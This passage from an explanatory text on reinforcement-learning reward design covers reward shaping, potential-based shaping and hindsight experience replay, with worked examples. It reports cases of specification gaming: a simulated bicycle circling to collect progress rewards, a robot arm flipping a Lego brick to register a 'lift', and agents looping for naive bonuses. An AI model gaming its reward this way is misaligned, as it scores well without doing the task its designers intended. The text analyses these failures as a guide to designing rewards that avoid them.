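Some outcomes are also hard to measure, such as a taxi's progress towards a destination. If the score is the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Most people would much rather have the second taxi. What a passenger loses by getting out early depends on why they are travelling. Someone on the way to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may want a snack, and the car usually has no information about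 which.

Obeying the law is also hard to score, since the penalties for breaking it include fines, lost time and occasionally prison. Passenger comfort includes the fear people feel when a car brakes later than they would have, even if it stops safely. Designers can survey passengers about this, but self-reports are biased and few passengers want to fill in a form after every ride. Whether people use the service again may be a better measure, but designers only learn that long after the drive.

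Money offers a common unit for at least some of these outcomes. If the designer can price each one, the weights follow from the prices. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. If a trip is worth $20 to the passenger, the indifference formula gives a break-even risk of about one death in 580,000 trips, before counting any other cost. But these prices often rest on what people are willing to pay, and richer people can pay more. By pricing everything in dollars, the designer therefore partly decides whose interests count, perhaps without noticing.

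Designers can also postpone the choice of weights. Some algorithms train a set of policies for different weightings, so an operator can select one later, for example when fuel prices change. This helps when the weights vary, but the operator still has to choose them, and no weighting can account for an outcome that the system does not measure. Knox lists this as an open problem. He argues that where a reward could cause dangerous behaviour and nobody can repair it, researchers should identify the task as one where reinforcement learning should not be used.

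## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the task

A reward that measures only the outcome can be accurate and still give an untrained agent nothing to learn from. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, each from four possible actions. An agent that acts at random will succeed about once in a million runs, and all its other runs will have the same return. Designers therefore often add rewards for partial progress, which is called reward shaping. The agent then maximises the total reward, and carelessly designed additions can affect that total more than the task itself does.

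### The circling bicycle

In the classic case, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent first had to learn to balance. Randløv (1998) explains in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") that the agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean, and that its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. It needed about 500 falls on average to learn. The signal was sparse, but beginners fall often, so the agent received many punishments it could learn from.

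In the second task, riding to a distant goal, a beginner almost never succeeds by luck. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) at first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote. Klassen (2016) quotes this passage in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theory of shaping. The agent earned a reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

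### The flipped Lego brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, had a simulated robot arm pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm and its fingers had nine joints, and each run lasted 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the agents never learned the task. Popov and colleagues then wrote rewards for the stages along the way:

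| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers approach the first brick | rises smoothly from 0 to 0.125 |
| Fingers are around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick approaches its place on the second brick | rises smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks are stacked | 1 |

With only the reward for lifting added, the agents learned to grasp, but very slowly. Also rewarding them for reaching the brick sped this up considerably, but they still didn't get beyond grasping. They learned to stack only with the smooth terms included, and then they learned the full task in under 10 million steps, which would take 16 real robots less than ten hours.

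It took several attempts to get the reward terms right. Some agents learned a grip that made stacking impossible. Others held the brick without stacking it, because the reward for holding stopped before the reward for stacking began. With the weights in the table, a brick held just above its place earns almost 0.5 per step and a stacked brick earns 1. If a failed attempt earns nothing for the rest of the run, letting go increases the expected reward only when it succeeds more than about half the time, and an agent early in training succeeds far less often.

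In the best-known failure, the reward for lifting depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm could raise that face by turning the brick upside down on the table, which is easier than picking it up. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains this failure and suggests also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. These additions describe the outcome better, but they would not have prevented the agents from holding the brick forever, because that behavior came from how the rewards added up over time.

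### Paying for changes in potential

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general solution to the circling problem in 1999. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task's reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The extra reward is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. If we ignore the discount, this works like altitude on a walk. Climbing earns points and descending loses them, so a walker who returns to the starting point ends up with no net points.

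To see why it works with discounting, add up the extra rewards over three steps, from s₀ to s₃:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. For a trajectory of T steps with return G, the shaped return is

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

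If the potential is zero where the trajectory ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left over. The agent can't influence this term, because it depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore raises or lowers the expected return of every policy from that start by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. (If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the result is the same.)

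The theorem is usually stated as a guarantee about the best policies, but the sum shows the stronger result that the gaps in expected return between policies don't change. A near-optimal policy therefore stays near-optimal, and a gamble is as attractive as before. A designer who has set a crash penalty based on an acceptable crash rate can add this kind of shaping without having to change the penalty.

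A short corridor shows the difference from a naive bonus. The agent starts two steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The starting cell has a potential of 2, the cell beside the goal has 3, and the goal has 0.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | Plus 1 for each step towards the goal | Plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal | 0.9 | 2.8 | −1.1 |
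| Walks back and forth between the two cells forever | 0 | 5.3 | −2.0 |

As in the previous section's grid, the naive bonus makes going back and forth better than walking to the goal, because earning 1 per round trip forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3. With potential-based shaping, stepping forward earns 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 and stepping back earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2, so a round trip loses 0.38 after discounting the second step. The discounted shaping rewards add up to −2 whether the agent walks to the goal or goes back and forth forever, so walking to the goal is still better by 0.9.

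### What has to be true

The potentials cancel only if F uses the same discount factor as the learning algorithm and the added rewards reach the agent unaltered. Without discounting, every trajectory must also end. Clipping each reward to between −1 and 1, as in the previous section, can prevent the cancellation because it may reduce a large gain but leave several small losses intact.

The potential of every final state should be zero, which is easy to get wrong because it seems natural to give the goal the highest potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what can happen when a task has more than one ending. Suppose an agent in a state of potential 0 can finish either with a reward of 0 in a state of potential 1,000, or with a reward of 100 in a state of potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the ending with no reward scores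 higher whenever γ is above about 0.1. Final potentials of zero prevent this, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up.

Grześ also sets the potential to zero when a run stops at a time limit. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) keeps the potential unchanged in that case. The right choice depends on how the learning algorithm treats the interruption. If it treats the last state as a real ending, the potential there has to be zero. If it adds an estimate of the reward still to come, the designer should keep the potential, because that estimate already includes the negative of the potential.

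This rule also explains why a constant bonus per step can ruin a task that ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using the potential −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. But a final state must have a potential of zero, so the bonus on the last step should be c/(1 − γ) instead of c. With c = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, that final bonus is 100, and leaving it out gives the agent a reason to prolong the task.

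Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an extra reward doesn't have the potential-based form, there is some environment and some task reward for which it changes the best policy. Other kinds of shaping can be harmless in a particular task, but none is safe for a designer who knows nothing about the environment's dynamics or the task's reward. In the corridor above, a naive bonus below about 0.27 per step towards the goal is harmless, because walking back and forth then earns less than finishing. At γ = 0.99 the limit drops to about 0.02. A designer who can calculate this limit can safely use a bonus below it, but otherwise needs a potential.

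Later work has looked beyond potential-based shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) offers a method for adding other shaping rewards while keeping the best policy. Exploration bonuses are a common candidate for such methods, since most are not potential-based.

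### Shaping as a first guess

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the objective, but it doesn't establish how much faster the agent will learn. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) clarifies the effect on learning by comparing two Q-learning agents. The first receives shaping rewards, while the second receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s in its table of estimated returns.

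After each step, Q-learning adjusts one entry in proportion to an error, which is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on what just happened. For the first agent the error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

Regrouping the terms gives

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

which is the error of the second agent. If both agents have the same experiences, they make the same adjustments, and their tables always differ by exactly Φ. They also choose actions in the same way, because adding the same number to every action in a state doesn't change which one looks best. This holds for all the usual selection rules, including those that sometimes pick an action at random.

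Potential-based shaping is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, and it can help only as much as a good first guess can. The best guess is each state's true value, the expected return under the best policy. With that potential, the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has less, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But calculating these values would amount to solving the task, so realistic potentials are rougher estimates. For example, in one of the grids Ng, Harada and Russell tested, a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the number of steps left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8.

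A poor guess at the starting values can make learning much slower. Wiewiora notes that when these values are too low, the number of steps an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. When the values are too high and the environment is deterministic, the number of steps grows only polynomially, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it tries another.

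Even with a perfect potential, learning depends on the agent's initial estimates of each action's value. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the true values as potentials in a 25-by-25 grid. When every estimate started at 0, the agent improved quickly but took much longer to become reliable, because it could not tell untried actions from the best ones it had already found. Starting the estimates 0.01 away from 0 solved this. When they started at 1 or −1, the agent hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. At 1, every action turns out worse than its initial estimate, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. At −1, a mediocre action looks better than the untried ones as soon as the agent tries it, so the agent tends to repeat it.

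For a small table, Wiewiora advises setting the starting values and skipping the shaping rewards. This is harder with a neural network, which has no separate entry for each state, so shaping is still a convenient way to supply an initial guess at the values. But when potentials are positive, shaping can penalize a small step in the right direction. At γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. An algorithm that reacts strongly to immediate rewards may learn to avoid such steps.

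### How much faster agents learn

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured these effects in a nine-by-nine grid with a line of lava across it. The agent had to find the single opening in the line while seeing only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid, and touching the lava ended the run. They trained ten agents with each reward for 3 million steps.

| Extra reward during training | Success after training | Share of early training runs that ended in lava |
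|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% |
| Potential based on straight-line distance to the goal | 61% | 53% |
| Potential based on the shortest open path | 93% | 29% |
| Naive bonus for getting closer in a straight line | 0% | 8% |

The naive bonus failed completely, and it also failed in all ten runs of an easier task with a wall in place of the lava. Agents trained with it moved in loops. Straight-line distance gave no clear benefit even in the safe form, because the direct route to the goal often leads into the lava. The shortest-path potential leads through the opening, and agents that used it learned faster. The evidence for faster learning was borderline with this field of view (p = 0.0499) but stronger with a smaller one. The potential was computed from a complete map that the agents never saw, so the designer had already solved much of the navigation problem.

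The deaths in lava happen because the potential is set to zero when a run ends. In this experiment, the potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway there, a step into the lava raised it from −0.5 to 0 and gave an immediate reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. An agent that carries on to the goal collects the same total intermediate reward, so dying is never the best policy, but an untrained agent hasn't learned this yet. The extra deaths only waste time in a simulation, but they would be a good reason not to use such a potential on a physical robot.

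Shaping sometimes made results worse. In the task with a wall, all ten agents with a five-by-five view learned without shaping, but three of ten never learned with the shortest-path potential. One possible explanation was that this potential gives a small positive reward for standing still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by shifting the potential to penalize standing still, but two of ten agents still failed, and the cause is unknown. *RECREG* (2026), a study of methods for keeping agents safe during training, also reports mixed results. In one of its grid tasks, automated potential-based shaping made one algorithm settle on a worse policy and another adopt a very cautious policy that earned no reward.

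Designers who train robots in obstacle courses face the same choice of how to measure distance. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2026 experiment with fast drones flying at 9 metres per second. Drones trained with a reward based on straight-line distance never succeeded, while those trained with one based on the shortest path succeeded 43.75% of the time. The shortest-path reward didn't use the exact potential-based form. Rewards for walking robots also still include hand-set terms, such as the bonus that HuMBLE gives a humanoid for every step of a run.

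### Designing the whole reward for speed

Potential-based shaping keeps the task's reward and adds to it. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) instead start from the desired policy and look for the reward that lets an agent learn it fastest. They used the first section's grid with a goal and a fire, with moves that sometimes slip sideways. Of about 10 million random reward functions, 5,000 made the desired policy optimal, and Q-learning learned that policy much faster with some of these than with others.

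Two properties of a reward help explain the differences. One is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. When it is large, small errors in the agent's estimates are less likely to change its choice. The other is how low the discount factor can be while the reward still leads to the right policy. If it can be low, the agent doesn't have to trace consequences far ahead. Sowerby and colleagues wrote a linear program that finds rewards with large action gaps that also work at low discount factors.

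One test of these results used a corridor of 60 cells with the goal at the far end. With a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, the action gap was 0.0024. With a penalty of 1 per step, it was 0.0485, about 20 times as large, and the agent learned faster. The penalty also encourages exploration, as the small penalty for hunger did in the Hungry-Thirsty grid.

A dense reward is useful only if it makes the right action clearly more valuable than the alternatives. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third cell and gave each a reward of −0.7, slightly better than the −1 for an ordinary cell. The agent learned more slowly than it did without subgoals, but it learned faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal. They also tested two rewards that differed in every cell. The one with an action gap near zero, meaning that the best action was worth barely more than the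 next best, did much worse than the other.

These results strongly support considering learning speed when designing rewards, but the method has a narrow use. It requires a full description of the environment and the policy the designer wants, and someone who has both has little need for reinforcement learning. The rewards it finds also preserve only the task's best policy and may change how the other policies rank, which matters if training stops early or the agent never becomes optimal.

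### Changing the potential and fading it out

A designer may want to revise the potentials during training, for example as a better map becomes available. The sum still telescopes if the extra reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

where Φₜ is the potential function in use at time t. The agent has to leave each state with the same potential it had on arrival. If the software updates the potentials between those two moments, the terms no longer cancel. Müller and Kudenko note that Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't extend to this case, since no fixed set of starting values can reproduce guesses that change later. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, goes a step further, with an expert who knows the best policy and adapts the reward to what the learner currently does.

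Another option is to reduce the shaping gradually until only the task's reward is left. Knox lists this among the safe methods, and it works for bonuses that aren't derived from a potential. The final objective is then correct, but the agent may not unlearn its earlier habits in the remaining time. If it has spent most of its training going in circles, it may have little experience of reaching the goal when the bonus disappears. The designer should leave enough training time after the shaping ends. For potential-based shaping, the shrinking weight should be applied to the potential itself, so that each state's weighted potential still cancels. Multiplying F by the weight at each step leaves a remainder that depends on the agent's route.

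### The case against shaping

Knox advises against shaping in general because it violates his rule of measuring only outcomes. The standard textbooks by Russell and Norvig and by Sutton and Barto give much the same advice, and Sutton and Barto add that knowledge about good behaviour belongs in the agent's initial policy or initial values. Wiewiora's result weakens this objection for potential-based shaping, because when values are stored in a table, shaping with a potential is equivalent to adding that potential to the initial values.

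The objection is much stronger against shaping as people usually practise it, where one reward function mixes the task and the hints. In the driving survey, Knox and his co-authors studied in detail eight papers with shaped rewards. None described the shaping separately from the true reward, used a recognised safe method, or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Three reported total reward as the agent's performance, so an agent could improve its score by following the hints.

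Knox recommends writing the task's reward first, without shaping, and adding any shaping as a separate function. The designer can then plot both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the task's return falls, the agent is learning to collect the shaping rewards instead of doing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle would have produced this pattern, since its reward for progress grew while it never reached the goal. The check takes almost no effort and is worth doing even with a potential, because mishandling the end of a run can break the guarantee.

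Other methods help an agent early in training without changing the reward. Popov and colleagues started training runs at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack the bricks, so some runs began with the task almost done and the agents succeeded early. The plain reward of 1 for stacked bricks was then enough, and every agent learned the task within a million steps. This method needs a person or a program that can already do the task. Hindsight experience replay needs neither, and in its original robot manipulation experiments it worked better with a plain success test than with a shaped reward.

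## Learning from a plain success test with hindsight experience replay

Hindsight experience replay keeps a plain success test and changes which goal a run counts towards, whereas shaping adds to a reward that is too sparse to learn from. For a robot that pushes a box to a target, the test only has to check whether the box is within a few centimetres of the target.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Hindsight Experience Replay* and explained it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. A standard learning algorithm learns only that the shot failed. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is a good example of how to hit that spot.

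### Policies that take a goal as input

To use such examples, the agent needs a policy that can aim at different targets. A goal-conditioned policy takes both the state and a goal as input, so a single network can learn to push the box anywhere on the table. The agent's estimates of future return also depend on the goal. The designer supplies three things:

- a set of possible goals, such as all the positions on the table
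- a test f(s, g), which equals 1 if state s meets goal g and 0 otherwise
- a map m(s), which gives a goal that state s meets; for the box, it simply reads off the box's position.

The reward is 0 if the state after the action passes the test and −1 if it doesn't. The agent therefore does best by reaching the goal quickly and staying there.

The agent stores its steps in a replay buffer, a large memory from which the training program draws random samples. Each entry contains a state, an action, the next state, a goal and a reward. Goal relabelling means storing an entry again with a different goal, one that the run did achieve. The agent chose the action in that entry while aiming at something else, so the learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen. Q-learning can do this. Its update stays the same except that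 the goal g is now an input, so the estimate Q(s, a, g) moves towards

r(s′, g) + γ max Q(s′, ·, g).

The goal affects which action the agent chooses, but a given push moves the box the same distance regardless of the goal. The step is therefore valid evidence for any goal. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn from the current policy's own choices, so they need a correction before they can use relabelled steps.

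### The algorithm, with one run worked by hand

The method repeats five steps:

1. Pick a starting state and a goal, and run the policy with some randomness in its actions.
2. Store each step with the original goal and its reward.
3. Choose extra goals that the run achieved, such as the one met by its final state.
4. Recompute the reward for each extra goal, and store the steps again with the new goals and rewards.
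5. Train on random samples from the buffer.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested this on strings of bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a target string. Suppose the string starts at 0000, the goal is 1011, and the run lasts four steps.

| Action | New string | Reward for the original goal, 1011 | Reward for the final string, 1001 | Reward for the halfway string, 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
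| Flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 2 | 1100 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Flip bit 4 | 1101 | −1 | −1 | not stored |
| Flip bit 2 | 1001 | −1 | 0 | not stored |

With the original goal, every step has the same reward and the agent learns almost nothing. When the goal is changed to 1001, it learns that flipping bit 2 of 1101 succeeds, and later updates pass this value back to the earlier steps. The last column shows a variant that also uses states from the middle of the run as goals, but only for the steps before them.

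This run is a poor route to 1001, because the agent flipped bit 2 and then flipped it back. The detour does no harm, since Q-learning doesn't copy the run. If flipping bit 4 turns 1000 into 1001 in another run, the agent can take that shortcut. The agent also hasn't reached 1011 yet, but after many relabelled runs, the network can learn that flipping a bit that differs from the goal is a good move, even for goals the agent has never reached.

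### Why an exploration bonus does not help with 40 bits

The experiment used random starting and target strings, and each run had as many steps as the strings had bits. DQN, a Q-learning system, solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits without hindsight experience replay and up to 50 bits with it.

There are 8,192 strings of 13 bits, so a run of random flips has at most about a 1 in 600 chance of hitting its target, which is rare but often enough to learn from. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion strings, and the chance falls to at most 1 in 27 billion.

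An exploration bonus would add little here, because a random agent already reaches new states most of the time. A million runs would cover at most 40 million strings, or 0.004% of the total. The target also changes with every run, so finding it once would help little. Hindsight works because the agent can start learning before it finds the target. A shaped reward based on the distance to the target string also solves this toy problem, but a measure of progress that works is much harder to find for a robot.

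### Pushing, sliding and lifting with a robot arm

The main experiments used a simulated Fetch robot with a seven-joint arm and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the fingers were locked and the arm had to move a box across a table. In the sliding task, the target was out of reach, so the arm had to hit a puck with the right force. In the pick-and-place task, the target was in the air. The robot learned with DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous movements in which one network chooses the actions and another estimates their returns.

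| Task | Success at the end of the run | DDPG alone | DDPG with an exploration bonus | DDPG with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | Box within 7 cm of the target | Not solved | Not solved | Almost perfect |
| Sliding | Puck within 20 cm of the target | Not solved | Some progress | Almost perfect with the best choice of goals |
| Pick-and-place | Box within 7 cm of the target | Not solved | Not solved | Almost perfect |

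Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the exploration bonus fairly, trying 44 settings and reporting the best. Half of the pick-and-place agents' training runs began with the box already in the gripper, and without this the agents didn't learn the task. The researchers later found that they didn't need to start runs this way if some of the targets were on the table.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* also compares ways of choosing the extra goals. Goals from anywhere in the agent's past training worked worst. Goals from later in the same episode worked best, with four or eight for each step. Only this strategy came close to solving the sliding task. Using more than eight made the results worse. Even with eight, only one replay entry in nine has the original goal, so the agent gets little practice with the goals it was given.

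Hindsight also helped when the target was the same in every run, but the agents learned faster when the targets varied. A designer who cares about only one target should therefore still train on several.

The researchers transferred a pick-and-place policy from the simulator to a real Fetch robot, with a separate network estimating the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in only two of five trials because it had learned from exact positions and failed when the estimates were slightly off. After the researchers retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in all five. Five trials are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that a policy trained only on a success test could work on a real arm.

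### Sparse and shaped rewards on the same tasks

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the success test with rewards based on the distance between the object and the target. Some penalised the remaining distance and others rewarded any reduction in it. The agent solved none of the tasks with these rewards, whether or not it used hindsight.

The best of these rewards was the negative squared distance, but it can still discourage learning. For example, when a box is 20 cm from its target, the agent receives a reward of −0.2², or −0.04, per step. If a clumsy push is equally likely to move the box 10 cm closer or 10 cm further away, the reward becomes −0.01 or −0.09, which averages −0.05, so an untrained agent does better by leaving the box alone. Some of the agents did learn not to touch it. The success test doesn't penalize such pushes, because it gives the same reward for a box 30 cm away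 as for one 20 cm away.

Later results were less one-sided. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) turned slightly modified versions of these tasks into a public benchmark and repeated the comparison. This time, agents with hindsight learned from distance-based rewards too, but they did better with the success test. Agents without hindsight usually learned more easily from distance-based rewards. Plappert and colleagues suggest that returns are simpler to estimate when the network only has to separate success from failure. They add that a distance reward favours the direct route even when getting a good grip on the object first would be better.

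Both experiments replaced the success test with a reward based on distance, so they are weak evidence against adding a potential to a success test, or against carefully staged rewards like those Popov and colleagues used to train an arm to stack bricks.

The benchmark also includes a simulated hand with 24 joints that has to turn a block, an egg or a pen to a given orientation. Agents trained with hindsight made at least some progress on every task but didn't fully solve the pen task. The software returns the desired goal and the achieved goal separately, and it can recompute the reward for any goal. In its announcement of the benchmark, OpenAI recommended the versions of the tasks that use a success test as the reward, because they are more realistic for robotics.

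### What the designer still has to define

With hindsight, the designer doesn't need to reward intermediate steps, but someone still has to define the goals, the success test and the map from states to goals. This is easy when the goal is a box's position and much harder when it is "fold the laundry". In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out that many states can meet such a goal, and that one state can meet several goals at once. Their test environment, based on the survival game Craftax, generates a new world for every run, so a particular target state would be useless as a goal. They instead wrote 512 conditions that a program can check, such as holding five pieces of wood or standing next to a furnace.

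The exact success test also affects which method looks better. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a method on a task where a robot arm moves a cylinder. One version reached the goal in 69% of runs but spent 39% of the remaining steps there. The other reached it in 48% of runs and stayed for 66% of the remaining steps. Which version is better depends on whether the cylinder has to stay at the target.

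A goal such as a box position also leaves out style, energy use and side effects. A robot that knocks a glass off the table while moving the box can still pass the test. If it breaks the glass and misses the target, relabelling turns the run into a success for the place where the box ended up. The designer can subtract a penalty for breakage or energy use from every reward, and relabelling won't change this penalty because it doesn't depend on the goal. But the designer must still choose its size, as with the crash penalty for a car.

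### When luck looks like skill

Relabelling can also mislead the agent when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent has to make a die show a particular number. It can throw the die once, which ends the run, or turn it by hand, which always works but takes seven moves. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor of 0.9, turning the die is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Throwing it is worth 1/6, or about 0.17.

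Now suppose half the entries in the buffer have their original goals and the other half have the number that came up. In the relabelled half, every throw is a success. If the training runs aim for each number equally often, the estimated value of a throw becomes

(1/6 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.58.

The agent will prefer to throw the die, and it will fail five times out of six.

Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove a general version of this in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*. They take any finite environment and add an action that moves the agent to a random state and leaves it stuck there. Hindsight overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in their experiment the agent learned to choose it every time. They also prove that the bias disappears when each action has only one possible result and every goal is reachable. This helps explain why the method does well on simulated robots. Plappert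 and colleagues report that they hadn't noticed the problem in practice.

*USHER*, a 2022 paper on correcting this bias, reweights the relabelled entries and reports higher success rates in a range of random environments. Blier and Ollivier's unbiased algorithms produce noisier estimates than hindsight replay and are less efficient when outcomes are certain. Before using plain relabelling, a designer should therefore check for actions whose results depend largely on chance.

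### Learning about every goal at once

Hindsight replay uses a few goals per step because each extra goal takes more computation. Matthews and colleagues avoid most of this extra computation with a network that outputs estimates for all the goals at once. With 512 goals, training was 34% slower than with one goal per step, while relabelling every step with every goal separately would have been 264 times slower than their method. The method should also avoid the bias towards lucky actions, because the choice of goals no longer depends on how the run turned out.

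In the full Craftax environment, hindsight replay helped a Q-learning agent only slightly, and learning about all goals helped much more. In a simpler version with 136 goals, hindsight replay did better. A network that has to cover every goal can be less accurate on easy ones, so the best results came from using that network to guide an ordinary goal-conditioned network. Learning about all goals requires a limited list of goals, although the designer can approximate positions on a plane with a grid.

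Contrastive reinforcement learning goes further and trains without a reward function. A network learns to distinguish states that came later in the same run from states in other runs. Its score for a state, an action and a goal indicates how likely the action is to lead to that goal, and the policy learns to choose actions with high scores. Like the best relabelling strategy for the robot arm, the method treats whatever the agent reached later as a goal.

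In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that this method improves greatly with deeper networks. They counted how many of a run's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot moves to a target | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid robot gets around a wall | 3 | 159 |
| Four-legged robot crosses a large maze | 61 | 441 |
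| Arm pushes an object, easy version | 308 | 762 |

The deep contrastive agents beat all the alternatives, including two with hindsight replay, in eight of ten tasks. Extra layers didn't help the hindsight agents and sometimes made them worse. The deep contrastive agents took much longer to train, at 11 hours on one humanoid task compared with about 36 minutes for one of the hindsight agents. Depth also brought little benefit when the agents learned from a fixed dataset instead of collecting their own experience.

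The humanoid results also show that a position goal specifies little about how the robot should get there. With a four-layer network, the robot fell or threw itself towards the target. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over the wall it was supposed to walk around. Both behaviours bring the robot closer to the goal, but an engineer probably wouldn't want a real humanoid to do either.

Networks of ordinary depth still have much room for improvement. Swaminathan and colleagues gave the policy the direction and distance to the goal in the contrastive network's representation, because a straight line on the map may lead through a wall. This raised the average success rate in seven of nine tasks, including from 4% to 55% in the easiest arm task. But no method they compared averaged above 75% in any task, and theirs requires a known map from states to goals.

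### Relabelling failures in words

Robots and software agents increasingly receive their goals in ordinary language, and no simple formula can then determine which goal a failed run achieved. Researchers now use another model to identify that goal. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to put a green container in a bowl. When it put a roll of tape in the bowl instead, a model that can interpret video relabelled the run as a success at "put the tape in the bowl".

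The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same instruction and learns from the differences in reward, so it learns nothing when all of them fail. The video model therefore picks one failed attempt, writes an instruction that fits it and scores the whole group against that instruction. It can also answer that the robot did nothing of interest or that the result is unclear. Removing either option slowed learning.

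On a real robot arm, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 training runs, compared with 22% without relabelling. In simulation, the method matched the final performance of ordinary training with about a fifth as many runs. The new instructions had to fit what the robot had done. In a microwave-closing task, success reached 94% with the right instructions but stayed at 0% when the researchers shuffled them between groups.

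Because the algorithm is on-policy, it also needs a correction for the changed instruction. The exact correction multiplies together the probability ratios from every step of a run, but the typical product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², too small to learn from. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step, which adds a small bias but keeps training stable.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) handles written answers by removing from the request the requirements that an answer failed to meet. Suppose a language model is asked for a summary in French in under 50 words, and it writes an 80-word summary in French. The method stores this answer as a success for the same request without the word limit, and also keeps the original failure. The model can then learn from a pass-or-fail reward even when it rarely meets every requirement.

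*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed runs in a similar way for agents that use websites and software tools. If an agent compares seven suppliers but picks one just above the price limit, its run can still serve as an example for a request with a higher limit. Requiring two different language models to approve each new goal reduced the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%. Adding the relabelled runs to training, instead of using only successful runs, raised success on unseen web tasks by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points. Relabelling 3,000 failed runs cost $2.98. Ding used older models such as GPT-4o, and the agents learned from examples and preferences instead of a reward.

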